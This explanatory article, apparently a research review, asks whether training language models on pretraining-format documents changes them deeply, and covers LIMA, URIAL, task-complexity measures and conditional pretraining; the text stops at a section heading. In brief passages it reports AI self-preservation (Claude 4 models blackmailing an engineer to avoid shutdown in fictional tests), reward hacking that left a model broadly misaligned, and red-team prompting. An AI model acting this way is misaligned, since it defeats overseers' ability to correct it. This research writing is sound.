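# Does training a language model in its pretraining format change it deeply or superficially?

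## The pretraining format, the chat format and four tests of depth

A large language model is a neural network that calculates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Developers build assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude from these networks in two broad phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. In post-training, developers train it to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. Much of this training uses marked-up conversations.

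Developers can also teach behaviour in the pretraining format, by writing articles or stories in which an assistant behaves as they wish and training the model to predict them in the same way it learned to predict other text. Researchers disagree about whether this changes what the model tends to do in general or only how it sounds in familiar settings. The question matters in practice, and *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a relevant failure at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The safety training of the Claude 4 models consisted mostly of ordinary chat. That had been enough for models that people mainly talked to, but in fictional tests where the model used email and other tools, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent its own shutdown.

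### From predicting text to answering questions

Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For a text of $T$ tokens, the loss (the number that training pushes down) is

$$L_{\text{text}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $P_\theta$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token that the model rated at 50% adds about 0.7 to the loss, and one that it rated at 1% adds 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to lower this sum over trillions of tokens. Every token counts, whether it comes from a physics textbook or an insult in a comment thread.

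A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It continues the text it is given, whereas an assistant would answer it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models respond to "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base named George W. Bush, then continued with text about gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

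Post-training usually begins with chat fine-tuning on transcripts that show the wanted behaviour. A chat template, which is a small piece of code, wraps each message in special marker tokens that show whose turn it is. The loss function stays the same as in pretraining except for a mask, which *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) writes out in essentially this form:

$$L_{\text{chat}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

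Here $m_t$ is 1 for the assistant's tokens and 0 for all others. The model's predictions still depend on the user's message, but the model isn't trained to write such messages. Developers also use a lower learning rate at this stage, so each update moves the weights less. Lambert says the rate is typically ten to a hundred times lower than in pretraining.

Post-training can also include preference training and reinforcement learning. In preference training, people or other models choose between two responses to the same prompt, and the model learns to produce responses like the chosen ones. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a learned scorer or an automatic checker grades them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Many of the experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

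Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) defines it as an intermediate phase that mixes specialised data with general pretraining text. If the phase uses only specialised data, the paper calls it continued pretraining.

### One behaviour written two ways

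Suppose a developer wants an assistant, here given the invented name Marlow, to admit uncertainty. In the pretraining format the lesson might be a news item:

> Pharmacists at a Leeds hospital spent the spring testing Marlow, an AI assistant, and were surprised by how readily it admitted doubt. When one of them described a tablet with a worn imprint, Marlow said it could not identify the drug and suggested ringing the manufacturer.

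The chat version begins with a marker that opens the user's turn, followed by the user's question about which drug is a round white tablet with half its imprint gone. One marker closes that turn, another opens the assistant's, and the assistant replies, "I can't tell from that description. The manufacturer or a pharmacist could check the full imprint."

With the usual mask, training on the chat version computes loss only on the reply, whereas training on the news item computes it on every word, including "Leeds" and "spring". The news item also describes what Marlow does without indicating that Marlow is the character the model will later play. The chat version trains the model to produce the behaviour in its own replies, where users will later see it.

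### What "format" can mean

These two texts differ in several ways at once, and research on the pretraining format has not always separated them. The most obvious difference is the chat markers. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) measured their effect when models are used, by asking eight small open models about themselves with and without the chat template, which adds these markers. With the template, 53% of answers contained a disclaimer such as "I'm just an AI". Without it, the same models gave one in 36% of answers, and the corresponding base models in 12%. Post-training had therefore changed the weights in a way that showed even in plain text. The markers added another 17 points, so some of what looks like a model's settled view of itself depends on a few tokens around the question.

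A text's genre, meaning whether it describes a behaviour or demonstrates it, is separate from its format. A forum thread in which a chemist writes "I don't know this one" demonstrates admitting doubt without any chat markers. Kutasov and colleagues put descriptions into chats by turning documents about Claude's values into conversations in which a user asks about those values and the assistant answers with the document's content. Developers mostly teach by demonstration, as *Programming by Backprop* (2025) points out, although much of what models read in pretraining consists of rules, instructions and descriptions without worked examples.

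The formats also differ in which tokens carry loss. Pretraining gives every token full weight, while the standard mask in instruction tuning gives weight only to the response. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025) gave prompt and response tokens separate weights between 0 and 1 and trained 525 models on different settings. Across fifteen pairings of a model with a dataset, the standard mask never produced the best average score, and full weight on all tokens did so once. The results show that changing the mask alone can change benchmark scores, but they are little evidence about values, because the benchmarks measured knowledge, reasoning, conversation and instruction following.

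The last component is timing. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, inserted short first-person moral reflections into about a tenth of the documents in a pretraining corpus. One model was trained on these reflections from the start and another only in midtraining. Both were trained on the same loss-carrying tokens and went through identical post-training, though the match is close but not perfect because the late model also processed the annotated documents a second time as context. Only early exposure changed which values the finished assistant ranked highest, but late exposure was enough to make it more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) gives an intuitive argument against each timing. Late training may be easy to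 remove, and early training may interfere before the model has learned basic language.

Even if each of the four components had only two settings, there would be sixteen possible designs. Studies that compare documents with chat often test just two of these, which differ in all four components. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained Llama 3.1 8B either on reports that link AI assistants with compassion for animals or on question-and-answer pairs with similar content. On their 26-question test of compassionate reasoning, the document model scored 77% and the chat model 40%. But the mask left the chat model with about 0.19 million relevant training tokens, against 5.12 million for the document model, a 27-fold difference. The texts also differed in markers, genre and length. Any of these differences could have produced the gap, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh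 present the result as a comparison of whole training pipelines. It can help a developer choose between the two pipelines, but it doesn't show which feature of the documents raised the score.

The solution is to hold other training variables fixed. *MathShikkha* (2026), a study of how small models learn mathematics in Bangla, applies the same mask to both of its training conditions for this reason. But if one condition has longer answers, it still trains on more tokens.

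### What would count as deep

A disposition here means a stable tendency to act in a certain way across situations, including ones unlike the training data. The behaviour can still vary in form. Minder and colleagues illustrate this for personas with a person who writes formally at work and casually to friends but keeps the same values. A Marlow disposed to admit doubt might do so in four words when asked for a date and in a paragraph when asked about a contract. It should consistently admit doubt when it lacks grounds for an answer, and not when it has them.

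Four tests bear on whether training has changed a model deeply. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) developed three of them in *Believe It or Not* for claims planted in a model, such as the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F.

They tested generalisation with tasks where the claim mattered but was not mentioned, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. A model that had only memorised a sentence about cakes would probably not use it in these tasks.

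Slocum and colleagues separately tested whether the model would keep to the claim when challenged. They told it that its latest training had contained something false and asked it to answer from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the claim over four turns. Supplying the claim in a prompt was enough for the generalisation tasks, but the prompted models often abandoned it under this pressure.

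To test internal representation, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations (the numbers passed between its layers). If the probe classifies the planted claim as true, the model represents it somewhat as it represents real knowledge. The prompted models also passed the ordinary version of this test, so it shouldn't be relied on alone. Probes also show only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Intervening directly on the activations comes closer to showing use. Maczan found a direction in the activations of three models that tracked disclaimers, and adding it when the chat template was absent brought disclaimers back to at least the level seen with the template.

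The remaining test is whether the change survives later training. This matters because developers rarely stop after one stage, and later stages may use unrelated material or material that works against the earlier training. The advantage that Brazilek and Tidmarsh measured for documents had disappeared after 5,000 samples of ordinary instruction data unrelated to animals.

A model can pass some of these tests and fail others. Suppose the developer trains Marlow on thousands of news items like the one above. Asked to summarise a medical file, Marlow flags two figures that it cannot reconcile, though no training text involved summaries. When a user insists that it knows an answer and should stop hedging, it still says it is unsure. The developer then fine-tunes it on customer-service transcripts that are brisk and correct and never express doubt. Afterwards, Marlow guesses when it doesn't know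 the answer. A probe on its activations can still separate the questions it can answer from those it cannot, but its answers no longer depend on that difference. Neither "deep" nor "shallow" describes this model well, because it passed the tests of generalisation and challenge but failed the test of later training, and kept only an internal trace of the change.

Jose and Stastny (2026) observed something similar in an experiment reported in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained a model on documents that presented reward hacking (earning a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded) as compatible with good behaviour. The model then endorsed this view in related contexts and defended it in debate. They expected this view to stop the model from concluding that it was a bad actor in general if it learned to hack in later reinforcement learning. Instead the model became broadly misaligned,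 more so than a model that had never seen the documents.

### Why expect depth, and why expect only knowledge

One argument for depth is that training on documents might shift the expectations a model falls back on when post-training doesn't guide it. Chat examples cannot cover every situation, and Kutasov and colleagues hypothesise that where they give no guidance, the model relies on what it learned to expect in pretraining, including how an AI in a dramatic story behaves. They found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a fictional scenario when the AI there had a name other than Claude. Minder and colleagues add that pretraining spans a far wider range of contexts than post-training, so values introduced late may form only a thin overlay. The superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that alignment training mainly selects a format and style for abilities acquired earlier, also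 gives reason to suspect that chat training is shallow.

The opposing argument is that a model needs only knowledge of a trait to predict text about it. A model can predict crime novels well without taking on the criminals' traits, and a model that predicts articles about Marlow may have learned only that Marlow admits doubt. Kutasov and colleagues accept much of this argument. They hold that documents are better for teaching knowledge, while chat mostly teaches the model how to use it. They also name as a key risk that a model will memorise a statement of values without internalising it. Even after training on such documents, their models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think.

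Both sides can cite an experiment by Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Couplings*. They trained two models on documents about invented characters who each had two unrelated traits. One character, Ducky, explains science in the manner of a rubber duck and discourages human friendships. After training on the documents alone, the models showed each trait in none or almost none of their own answers, as the knowledge-only view predicts. Hahm and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on question-and-answer pairs that showed one trait, such as the duck-like explanations. After this, the other trait appeared in 23% to 93% of test answers, depending on the character and the model. The same fine-tuning without the documents did not produce the other trait.

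By the definition above, the documents had not created a disposition, because the models had no tendency to act on either trait. But the documents had done more than store a fact for recall, because they changed what the models learned from the next round of training. The behaviour should appear only when someone asks about the character in the documents or asks the model to play it, unless something later ties that character to the assistant that answers users. In that case, the behaviour should also appear in situations that the chat training never covered.

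## The superficial alignment hypothesis and prompting a base model

A developer can use the pretraining format without changing any weights by writing the start of a document, such as a transcript of a helpful assistant, and having a base model continue it. If this worked as well as post-training, chat training would seem to do little more than make assistant behavior the default. The superficial alignment hypothesis predicts something close to this, and researchers have tested it with such prompts.

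### A thousand examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the hypothesis in *LIMA*. They proposed that a model acquires nearly all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can write a forum quarrel, a recipe or a patient expert's answer, and on this view alignment teaches it to pick the expert's answer when a user asks something. They drew the testable corollary that a rather small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

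The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts with responses, about 750,000 tokens in all. Three quarters of the examples came from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. The prompts covered many subjects, but the responses were all in the style of a helpful assistant. The researchers used no preference training or reinforcement learning.

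Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with assistants from early 2023 on 300 new prompts. They judged its response at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%. LIMA also did better than a model fine-tuned from the same base on 52,000 examples. In a separate experiment on a 7B model, increasing the training data up to sixteenfold did not raise ChatGPT's ratings of its answers.

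LIMA was trained on 1,000 single exchanges, and in live dialogues it failed on 15 of 42 turns. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 sample dialogues and trained again from the base model, it failed on 1 of 46. They took such a large gain from so few examples as a sign that the base model already had the ability to converse.

The evidence on safety was weaker. Thirteen of the training examples showed the assistant partly or wholly refusing a harmful request. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It tended to fail when the intent was implicit. For example, when a user proposed slipping something into a barking dog's food, it recommended a drug. The model had learned how to phrase a refusal from a few examples, but it was less reliable at recognising when to refuse.

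### Comparing two models token by token

Zhou and colleagues inferred what alignment changes from how little data it needs. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for the change directly. They recorded a tuned model's answer to a question, always taking the most probable token. At each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the tuned model's answer up to that point, and noted where it ranked the tuned model's next token. They called the position unshifted if the base model ranked that token first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

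Across 1,000 questions, the base model ranked the tuned model's token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The remaining 7.8% were shifted, slightly more than the 5% to 7% that Lin and colleagues reported for three pairs of 7B models. The shifted tokens were mostly openers and connectives, such as "Thank", "Here" and "However", and words used in refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Words that carried facts were mostly unshifted. In an answer that named the Chihuahua, for example, the base model's first choices already included the breed, its weight and its length. The two models also agreed more as an answer went on, and after about five tokens the tuned model's choice was on average within the base model's top five.

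These percentages make the models look more alike than they would if each wrote its own answer, because the base model is given the tuned model's preceding words at every step. If the disagreements at 22.3% of positions were randomly distributed, the chance that the base model, always taking its own top choice, would reproduce even the first 20 tokens would be $0.777^{20}$, or about 0.6%. The disagreements actually cluster near the beginning, where they most affect the direction of the answer. Once an answer opens with "I'm sorry, but I", most of what follows is predictable, so only a couple of tokens may count as shifted even though the user receives a refusal instead of instructions. This clustering is also one reason why safety training can be fragile.

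*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with versions of it trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In one version, token probabilities were almost the same as the base model's at more than 98% of positions. The team then had the base model write solutions to problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, but substituted the trained model's choice where the two models diverged most. Replacing fewer than 4% of tokens, about 38 per solution, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the trained model's own level. Conversely, inserting about 29 of the base model's choices into the trained model's solutions lowered accuracy to 8%. Many of the substitutes looked interchangeable to a human reader with the words they replaced.

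The share of shifted tokens is therefore a poor measure of how much training changes what a model can do. The results still fit the idea that training selects among options the base model already has, since over 90% of the trained version's first choices at the divergent positions were among the base model's top three. But other training methods move the model further from its base. The Qwen Pilot Team found that supervised fine-tuning shifted far more positions, and *Rebellious Student* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning method that promoted tokens to which the base model gave a probability below 0.1% more than ten times as often as alternative methods did.

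### An assistant made from a prompt

If tuning mostly changes openings and style, a prompt might be able to supply both. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a method that places the same 1,011 tokens before every user's question. The text describes a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, then gives three sample questions with answers. Because a base model continues the text it is given, it is likely to produce another answer of the same kind. The sample answers open with a friendly sentence about the question, list numbered points and end with a short summary. One of the questions asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the sample answer expresses sympathy, explains the ethical problem and suggests what to do instead.

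GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded answers to 1,000 instructions on a scale from 1 to 5. Llama 2 7B averaged 2.90 with a bare question-and-answer template and 4.33 with URIAL, while Meta's tuned version averaged 4.47. Two stronger base models scored higher with URIAL than their officially tuned versions did: Mistral 7B scored 4.63 against 4.44, and Llama 2 70B scored 4.74 against 4.67. On the safety questions, Llama 2 7B rose from 1.57 to 4.29 with three examples and to 4.97 with eight, nearly matching the tuned model's 5.00. A base model with no safety training could evidently write safe answers to harmful requests when given a suitable prompt.

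Lin and colleagues also found cases where tuning had made answers worse. For example, the tuned Mistral answered no when asked whether Facebook had changed its corporate name, while the prompted base model gave the new name, Meta. They still expected tuning to remain necessary for coding, mathematics and agents.

Their own test set flattered the method somewhat. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, ran URIAL on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades the answer to a question and then the answer to a follow-up, each out of 10. They compared nine base models with their official tuned versions, of which these are five:

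| Base model | First answer, prompted | First answer, tuned | Follow-up, prompted | Follow-up, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Prompting did better than post-training on first answers only for Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 2 70B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. It did worse on follow-ups for all nine models. The gap was also wider for newer models, but developers had meanwhile improved both their base models and their post-training, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

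Zhao and colleagues then tested which parts of the prompt mattered. Much of its success came from the way Lin and colleagues had generated the text, always taking the most probable token and penalising repetition. With those settings, Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.61 on first answers without any examples, against 7.00 with them. The examples largely added style. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the sample questions and kept only the answers, Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.83, barely below its 6.95 with complete pairs. Its score fell to 3.73 when they kept the questions but paired them with answers to other kinds of task, in an unsuitable style. Adding good examples improved first answers only up to somewhere between 10 and 30 examples.

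The experiment most relevant to depth used the same examples either as a prompt or as fine-tuning data. For first answers from Mistral 7B v0.2, the two methods were about equal up to 50 examples, and beyond that only fine-tuning kept improving. For Llama 3.1 8B, 20 to 30 examples in the prompt did as well as fine-tuning on 2,000 or more. Fine-tuning also improved the models' answers to follow-up questions, even though none of the examples contained one. Adding more examples to the prompt made those answers worse, until they fell below those of a base model with no prompt. Examples with two turns reversed part of this decline, raising Llama 3.1 8B's score from 5.31 to 6.44.

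Training on the text therefore produced broader generalisation than putting the same text in the context. A follow-up question differs only modestly from the examples, but the result agrees with Slocum and colleagues' finding that beliefs supplied by prompt often did not persist when the model was challenged.

### What more post-training data buys

Conversational tests with a judge are a natural place for gains to level off early, because they reward style and style is quick to learn. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, made this criticism and turned to tasks with answers they could check. They fine-tuned models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on growing amounts of data for grade-school mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that need two steps of reasoning. Accuracy $P$, in per cent, rose with the number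 of examples $D$ roughly as

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}$$

For Llama 3 8B in mathematics, they fitted $a = 19.47$ and $b = 7.66$. The curve gives about 36% accuracy after 100 examples, 48% after 1,000 and 62% after the full 7,500, so each tenfold increase in data multiplies accuracy by 1.35. In coding, where $b$ was 23.43, the same increase multiplies it by only 1.10. The mathematics curve would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples, so it must eventually flatten, but in the range they tested, accuracy had not saturated after 1,000 examples.

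They also showed that a judge can strongly prefer the less accurate of two models. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA data and another on 1,000 mathematics examples, then gave both the mathematics test. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the problems and the mathematics copy 46.5%. But GPT-4o, using the comparison prompt from the LIMA study, preferred the LIMA copy's response 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's 0.24% of the time. The judge did prefer the more accurate model on the two-step questions. Still, because such a judge can strongly prefer wrong answers, its preferences can't show that LIMA's 1,000 examples brought out everything the base model could do.

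An analysis of the models' mistakes separated formatting errors from reasoning errors. After 100 examples the models had mostly stopped making formatting errors, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. Reasoning errors kept falling with 1,000 examples and fell further with the full training set. In a later summary of this work, Raghavendra says that the first examples teach the model a step-by-step style of reasoning, which may not be correct, and that more examples help but are expensive for what they add.

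Raghavendra and colleagues also tested new knowledge, using 100 news events that occurred after Llama 3 8B's training cutoff. They first fine-tuned one copy of the model on two-step reasoning about older facts, then trained both this copy and the base model on the events in question-and-answer form. On questions that required combining an event with another fact, the copy trained on reasoning scored 55% and the base model 37%. The earlier fine-tuning improved the model's use of the new facts even though it contained none of them.

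They also trained the base model on the events as plain text, in the pretraining format. It then answered 35% of direct questions and 16% of two-step ones, compared with 65% and 37% after training on questions and answers. This is weak evidence against training on plain text, because the question-and-answer training included the questions used in the direct test.

None of this settles whether the extra examples created an ability or made an existing one more reliable. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both when they write that models may improve their reasoning "or learn to apply it effectively". Zhou and colleagues could accept the second possibility with little change to their hypothesis.

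### Task complexity

Part of the trouble was that "knowledge", "capabilities" and "format" had no agreed definitions. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) replaced these words with a quantity from algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs.

They define a task $T$ by its possible inputs and outputs, a probability distribution over the inputs, and a function that scores each output. In grade-school mathematics an input might be "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?", and the function gives 1 to the answer "five" and 0 to a wrong one. The score of a program is its average over the distribution of inputs. The complexity of the task at a target score $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches the target:

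$$C(T_\delta) = \min_{P}\,\{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

A self-contained program that solved 90% of such problems would presumably be very long, because it would have to include everything needed to interpret English and plan a calculation. Now let the program use the weights $\theta$ of a language model without counting their length:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

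The difference between the two quantities is the information the model contains about the task at that level of performance. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that $C(T_\delta)$ is high and $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is low for many tasks of practical interest.

No algorithm can compute these minimum lengths, but any program that reaches the target gives an upper bound, so the practical task is to find short programs that work. Vergara-Browne and colleagues wrote theirs in Python and counted the script and its data toward the length, but not the standard libraries. Some programs contain a compressed prompt. Others contain compressed training examples and fine-tune the model on them each time they run. A third group contains the trained weights of a small adapter, such as a LoRA.

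The model itself compresses the text. A token that it gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to store, which is the token's pretraining loss expressed in bits. Text that the model predicts well therefore adds little to the length of a program.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one solved problem in the prompt raises a base model's accuracy to 60%. If the problem and its solution are 120 tokens long and average 2 bits per token, they take 240 bits. The script for running a prompt takes another 3,704 bits in the researchers' implementation, for a total of 3,944 bits, or just under half a kilobyte. Suppose also that an adapter with a million weights reaches 70%. At 16 bits per weight, it takes 16 million bits, or 2 megabytes. The complexity of the task given this model is then at most 3,944 bits for a target of 60% and at most a little over 16 million bits for a target of 70%. These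 are upper bounds, so they would still hold if someone found a shorter program for either target.

The programs measured were often as short as the one in this example. The researchers used three open models, SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and OLMo 3 32B. Without adaptation, these solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school math problems. A 4,358-bit program raised OLMo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. A 3,992-bit program raised OLMo 3 7B's score for translating English into French from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. For instruction following, all three models reached their best scores with programs of slightly more than 10 million bits, or about 1.25 megabytes. Prompts were usually the best programs at the shortest lengths, small training sets at medium lengths and adapters at the longest lengths.

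### Random, pretrained and post-trained checkpoints

The same method can show what each phase of training contributes. For OLMo 3 7B with random weights, no program that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried scored above 1.1% in mathematics or 26.6% in instruction following. After pretraining, the best programs scored 67.6% and 68.5%, but they were long, at about 5 million bits for mathematics and 25 million for instruction following.

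After post-training, a program of about 10,000 bits, little more than a kilobyte, did almost as well as any longer one. The best scores also rose, for SmolLM3 from 58.4% to 82.8% in mathematics and from 49.6% to 70.5% in instruction following. The superficial alignment hypothesis would predict that post-training shortens the program needed for good performance. The rise in the best scores fits the hypothesis less easily, although part of it may come from a failure to find the best programs for the pretrained model.

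Some of these figures may be misleading. Pretrained SmolLM3 reached its best mathematics score only at about 50 billion bits, or 6 gigabytes. That is roughly the size of its three billion weights at 16 bits each, so the figure reflects the space needed to store a fully fine-tuned copy, and the true minimum may be far lower. The researchers also point out that the post-training of both models included training data for the mathematics and instruction tests, so it prepared them for those tests specifically. In most of their experiments, "pretrained" means the end of the first training stage. If it does here too, the measured effect of post-training includes the effects of midtraining, which for SmolLM3 covered 3.2 trillion tokens.

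### How far the reformulation answers the critics

Task complexity is compatible with the steady gains that Raghavendra and colleagues measured, because a higher target may require more bits. OLMo 3 32B reached 72.2% in mathematics with 4,358 bits and 78.4% with 1.2 million, so about six more points took about 275 times as much information. Even the largest programs did not score much higher. On this account, Zhou and colleagues described what a model can do with little added information, and Raghavendra and colleagues described the further gains that require much more.

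Chen and colleagues (2025) raised another objection. They counted knowledge as superficial only if a model could express it after changes to its output layer alone, and by that standard mathematical reasoning was not superficial. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that adapting only the output layer gives programs that are neither short nor accurate, and they see no reason to restrict the term "superficial" to what a single linear layer can read out.

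These replies make the hypothesis relative to a budget and a target, and the researchers decline to say which budgets count as small. A critic who thinks 25 million bits is a lot can therefore accept every measurement and still reject the hypothesis. Program length also doesn't show whether the bits give access to an ability the model already has or add a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a related measure, also in bits, meant to distinguish these two cases.

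Nobody has a good way to estimate $C(T_\delta)$, the complexity without a model, so the information that a model contains about a task has been defined but not measured. The method also counts only the length of the finished program, not the work of finding it. A small adapter may have needed hundreds of thousands of training examples, none of which add to its length. A behaviour that takes few bits can therefore still take a developer a lot of work to produce.

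The most important limit of task complexity as a measure of depth is that the score is an average over one fixed distribution of inputs. Suppose two short programs both make a base model, in the role of the assistant Marlow, admit doubt on 90% of the trivia questions it cannot answer. One is a prompt whose examples all end with "but I'm not certain", and the other fine-tunes the model on varied exchanges. When a user asks about a contract, the prompted model might attach that phrase to every clause, while the fine-tuned model might flag only the ambiguous one. If the programs are equally long, task complexity cannot distinguish them. It also doesn't measure how the model behaves when a user argues with it or after a developer trains it further.

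### Why cheap to elicit does not mean weak

A behaviour can be more than a matter of style even if a thousand examples or half a kilobyte is enough to produce it, because the information needed to select something does not measure what is selected. A single bit can select between two long programs that are already on a computer. In the same way, one sentence can make a base model continue a story as a careful pharmacist or as a swindler. The two differ in more than style, since the swindler will lie about matters that the sentence did not cover.

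A small amount of information also does not imply a small change inside the model. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found that post-training left the representation of a text largely intact, as the superficial alignment hypothesis suggests, but changed how models used that representation, and that this change reached well below the final layers.

Nor is a behaviour deep just because it is easy to elicit. A 1,011-token prompt can make a base model act as a safe assistant, but a different prompt of the same length may make it act as something else. To learn whether the model has a disposition, one would also need to know what it does by default and how much it takes to change that. The post-trained checkpoints give part of the answer, since they perform well with almost no program, but Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not measure how many bits it would take to make them stop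 performing well.

A small training set can have a broad effect because of what the model learned in pretraining. If the model can already predict a character in detail, a few examples may be enough to select that character, and the model can then also show traits that weren't in the examples, as Hahm and colleagues found with Ducky.

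## Training with a label or a prompt attached to the text

Developers can make prompting more reliable by attaching labels to the training text. A label may be a single token that means "good", the web address a document came from, or a system prompt (an instruction placed before a conversation). The model learns to predict text given its label, and the developer later decides which label to supply, if any.

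### What a model learns from labelled text

Ordinary pretraining teaches a model $P(\text{text})$, the probability of each text in the whole mixture. Labels teach it $P(\text{text} \mid \text{label})$. If every text is either good or bad, the two are related by

$$P(\text{text}) = P(\text{good})\,P(\text{text} \mid \text{good}) + P(\text{bad})\,P(\text{text} \mid \text{bad})$$

Suppose a training set contains 900 civil comments and 100 insulting ones. A model that learned this mixture exactly would write insults 10% of the time. Now suppose a classifier labels the comments before training, but misses 20 of the insults and wrongly marks 45 civil comments as bad. The good label then covers 875 comments, including 20 insults, and the bad label covers 125, including 80 insults. After training, the share of insults in the model's output depends on how the developer starts the text:

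| Start of the text | Insults with perfect labels | Insults with this classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Good label | 0% | 2.3% |
| Bad label | 100% | 64% |
| No label | 10% | 10% |

The last row assumes that the model also saw a few unlabelled comments in the same 90:10 mix. Without them, the model would never have seen a comment start without a label. It might then write a label itself, choosing "good" 87.5% of the time, and write a comment to match, which would again give 10% insults.

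Deleting the 125 comments marked bad would also lower the rate of insults to 2.3%, but it would leave the model few insults to learn from. The labelled model has learned from all of them, and prompting it with the bad label raises the rate from 10% to 64%.

### Good and bad tokens in pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested this approach, known as conditional training, on small models of 124 million parameters. They split 3.3 billion tokens of text into segments, which were sentences for prose and lines for code, and gave each segment $x^i$ an automatic score $R(x^i)$. For offensive language, the score was minus the probability of toxicity according to a classifier. For personal information, such as email addresses, and for breaches of the Python style guide, it was minus the number of instances per character. Each segment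 then received a label $c^i$:

$$c^i = \begin{cases} \text{good} & \text{if } R(x^i) \ge t \\ \text{bad} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The researchers tuned the threshold $t$ for each task. For personal information and code style they settled on 0, so a single violation was enough for the bad token. The model learned to predict labels and segments together:

$$L_{\text{cond}}(\theta) = -\log P_\theta(c^1, x^1, c^2, x^2, \dots, c^n, x^n)$$

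They left a random 1% of segments unlabelled, which slightly improved the model's general ability. To generate prose, they gave the model the "good" label and then blocked it from producing either label, so it could not switch to "bad" partway through.

Average toxicity across 4,096 samples was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 with the good token, about thirteen times lower. The labelled models did about as well as ordinary ones on language benchmarks but worse on programming problems. Filtering, which dropped whole documents with poor average scores, was the closest competitor. It produced the cleanest code, but on two of the three tasks it lost more general ability than any other method. This comparison differs slightly from the one in the toy case because the labels applied to single sentences or lines and the filter to whole documents.

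Korbak and colleagues then had another model spend ten rounds writing prompts meant to provoke violations. After the last round, the labelled models still scored up to ten times better than ordinary ones on toxicity and personal information, but their scores had kept worsening from round to round without levelling off. The good token is only one part of the context, and an abusive prompt can presumably outweigh it.

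Labels also worked better when the researchers used them from the start. They took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training and added labels for the remainder. On personal information, the final score (lower is better) was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with labels from halfway and 0.0023 with labels for only the last tenth. The late models also saw fewer labelled tokens, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Adding the new label tokens to a partly trained model disrupted it for about the first 100 million tokens of further training, a third of the shortest run.

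### Web addresses as labels

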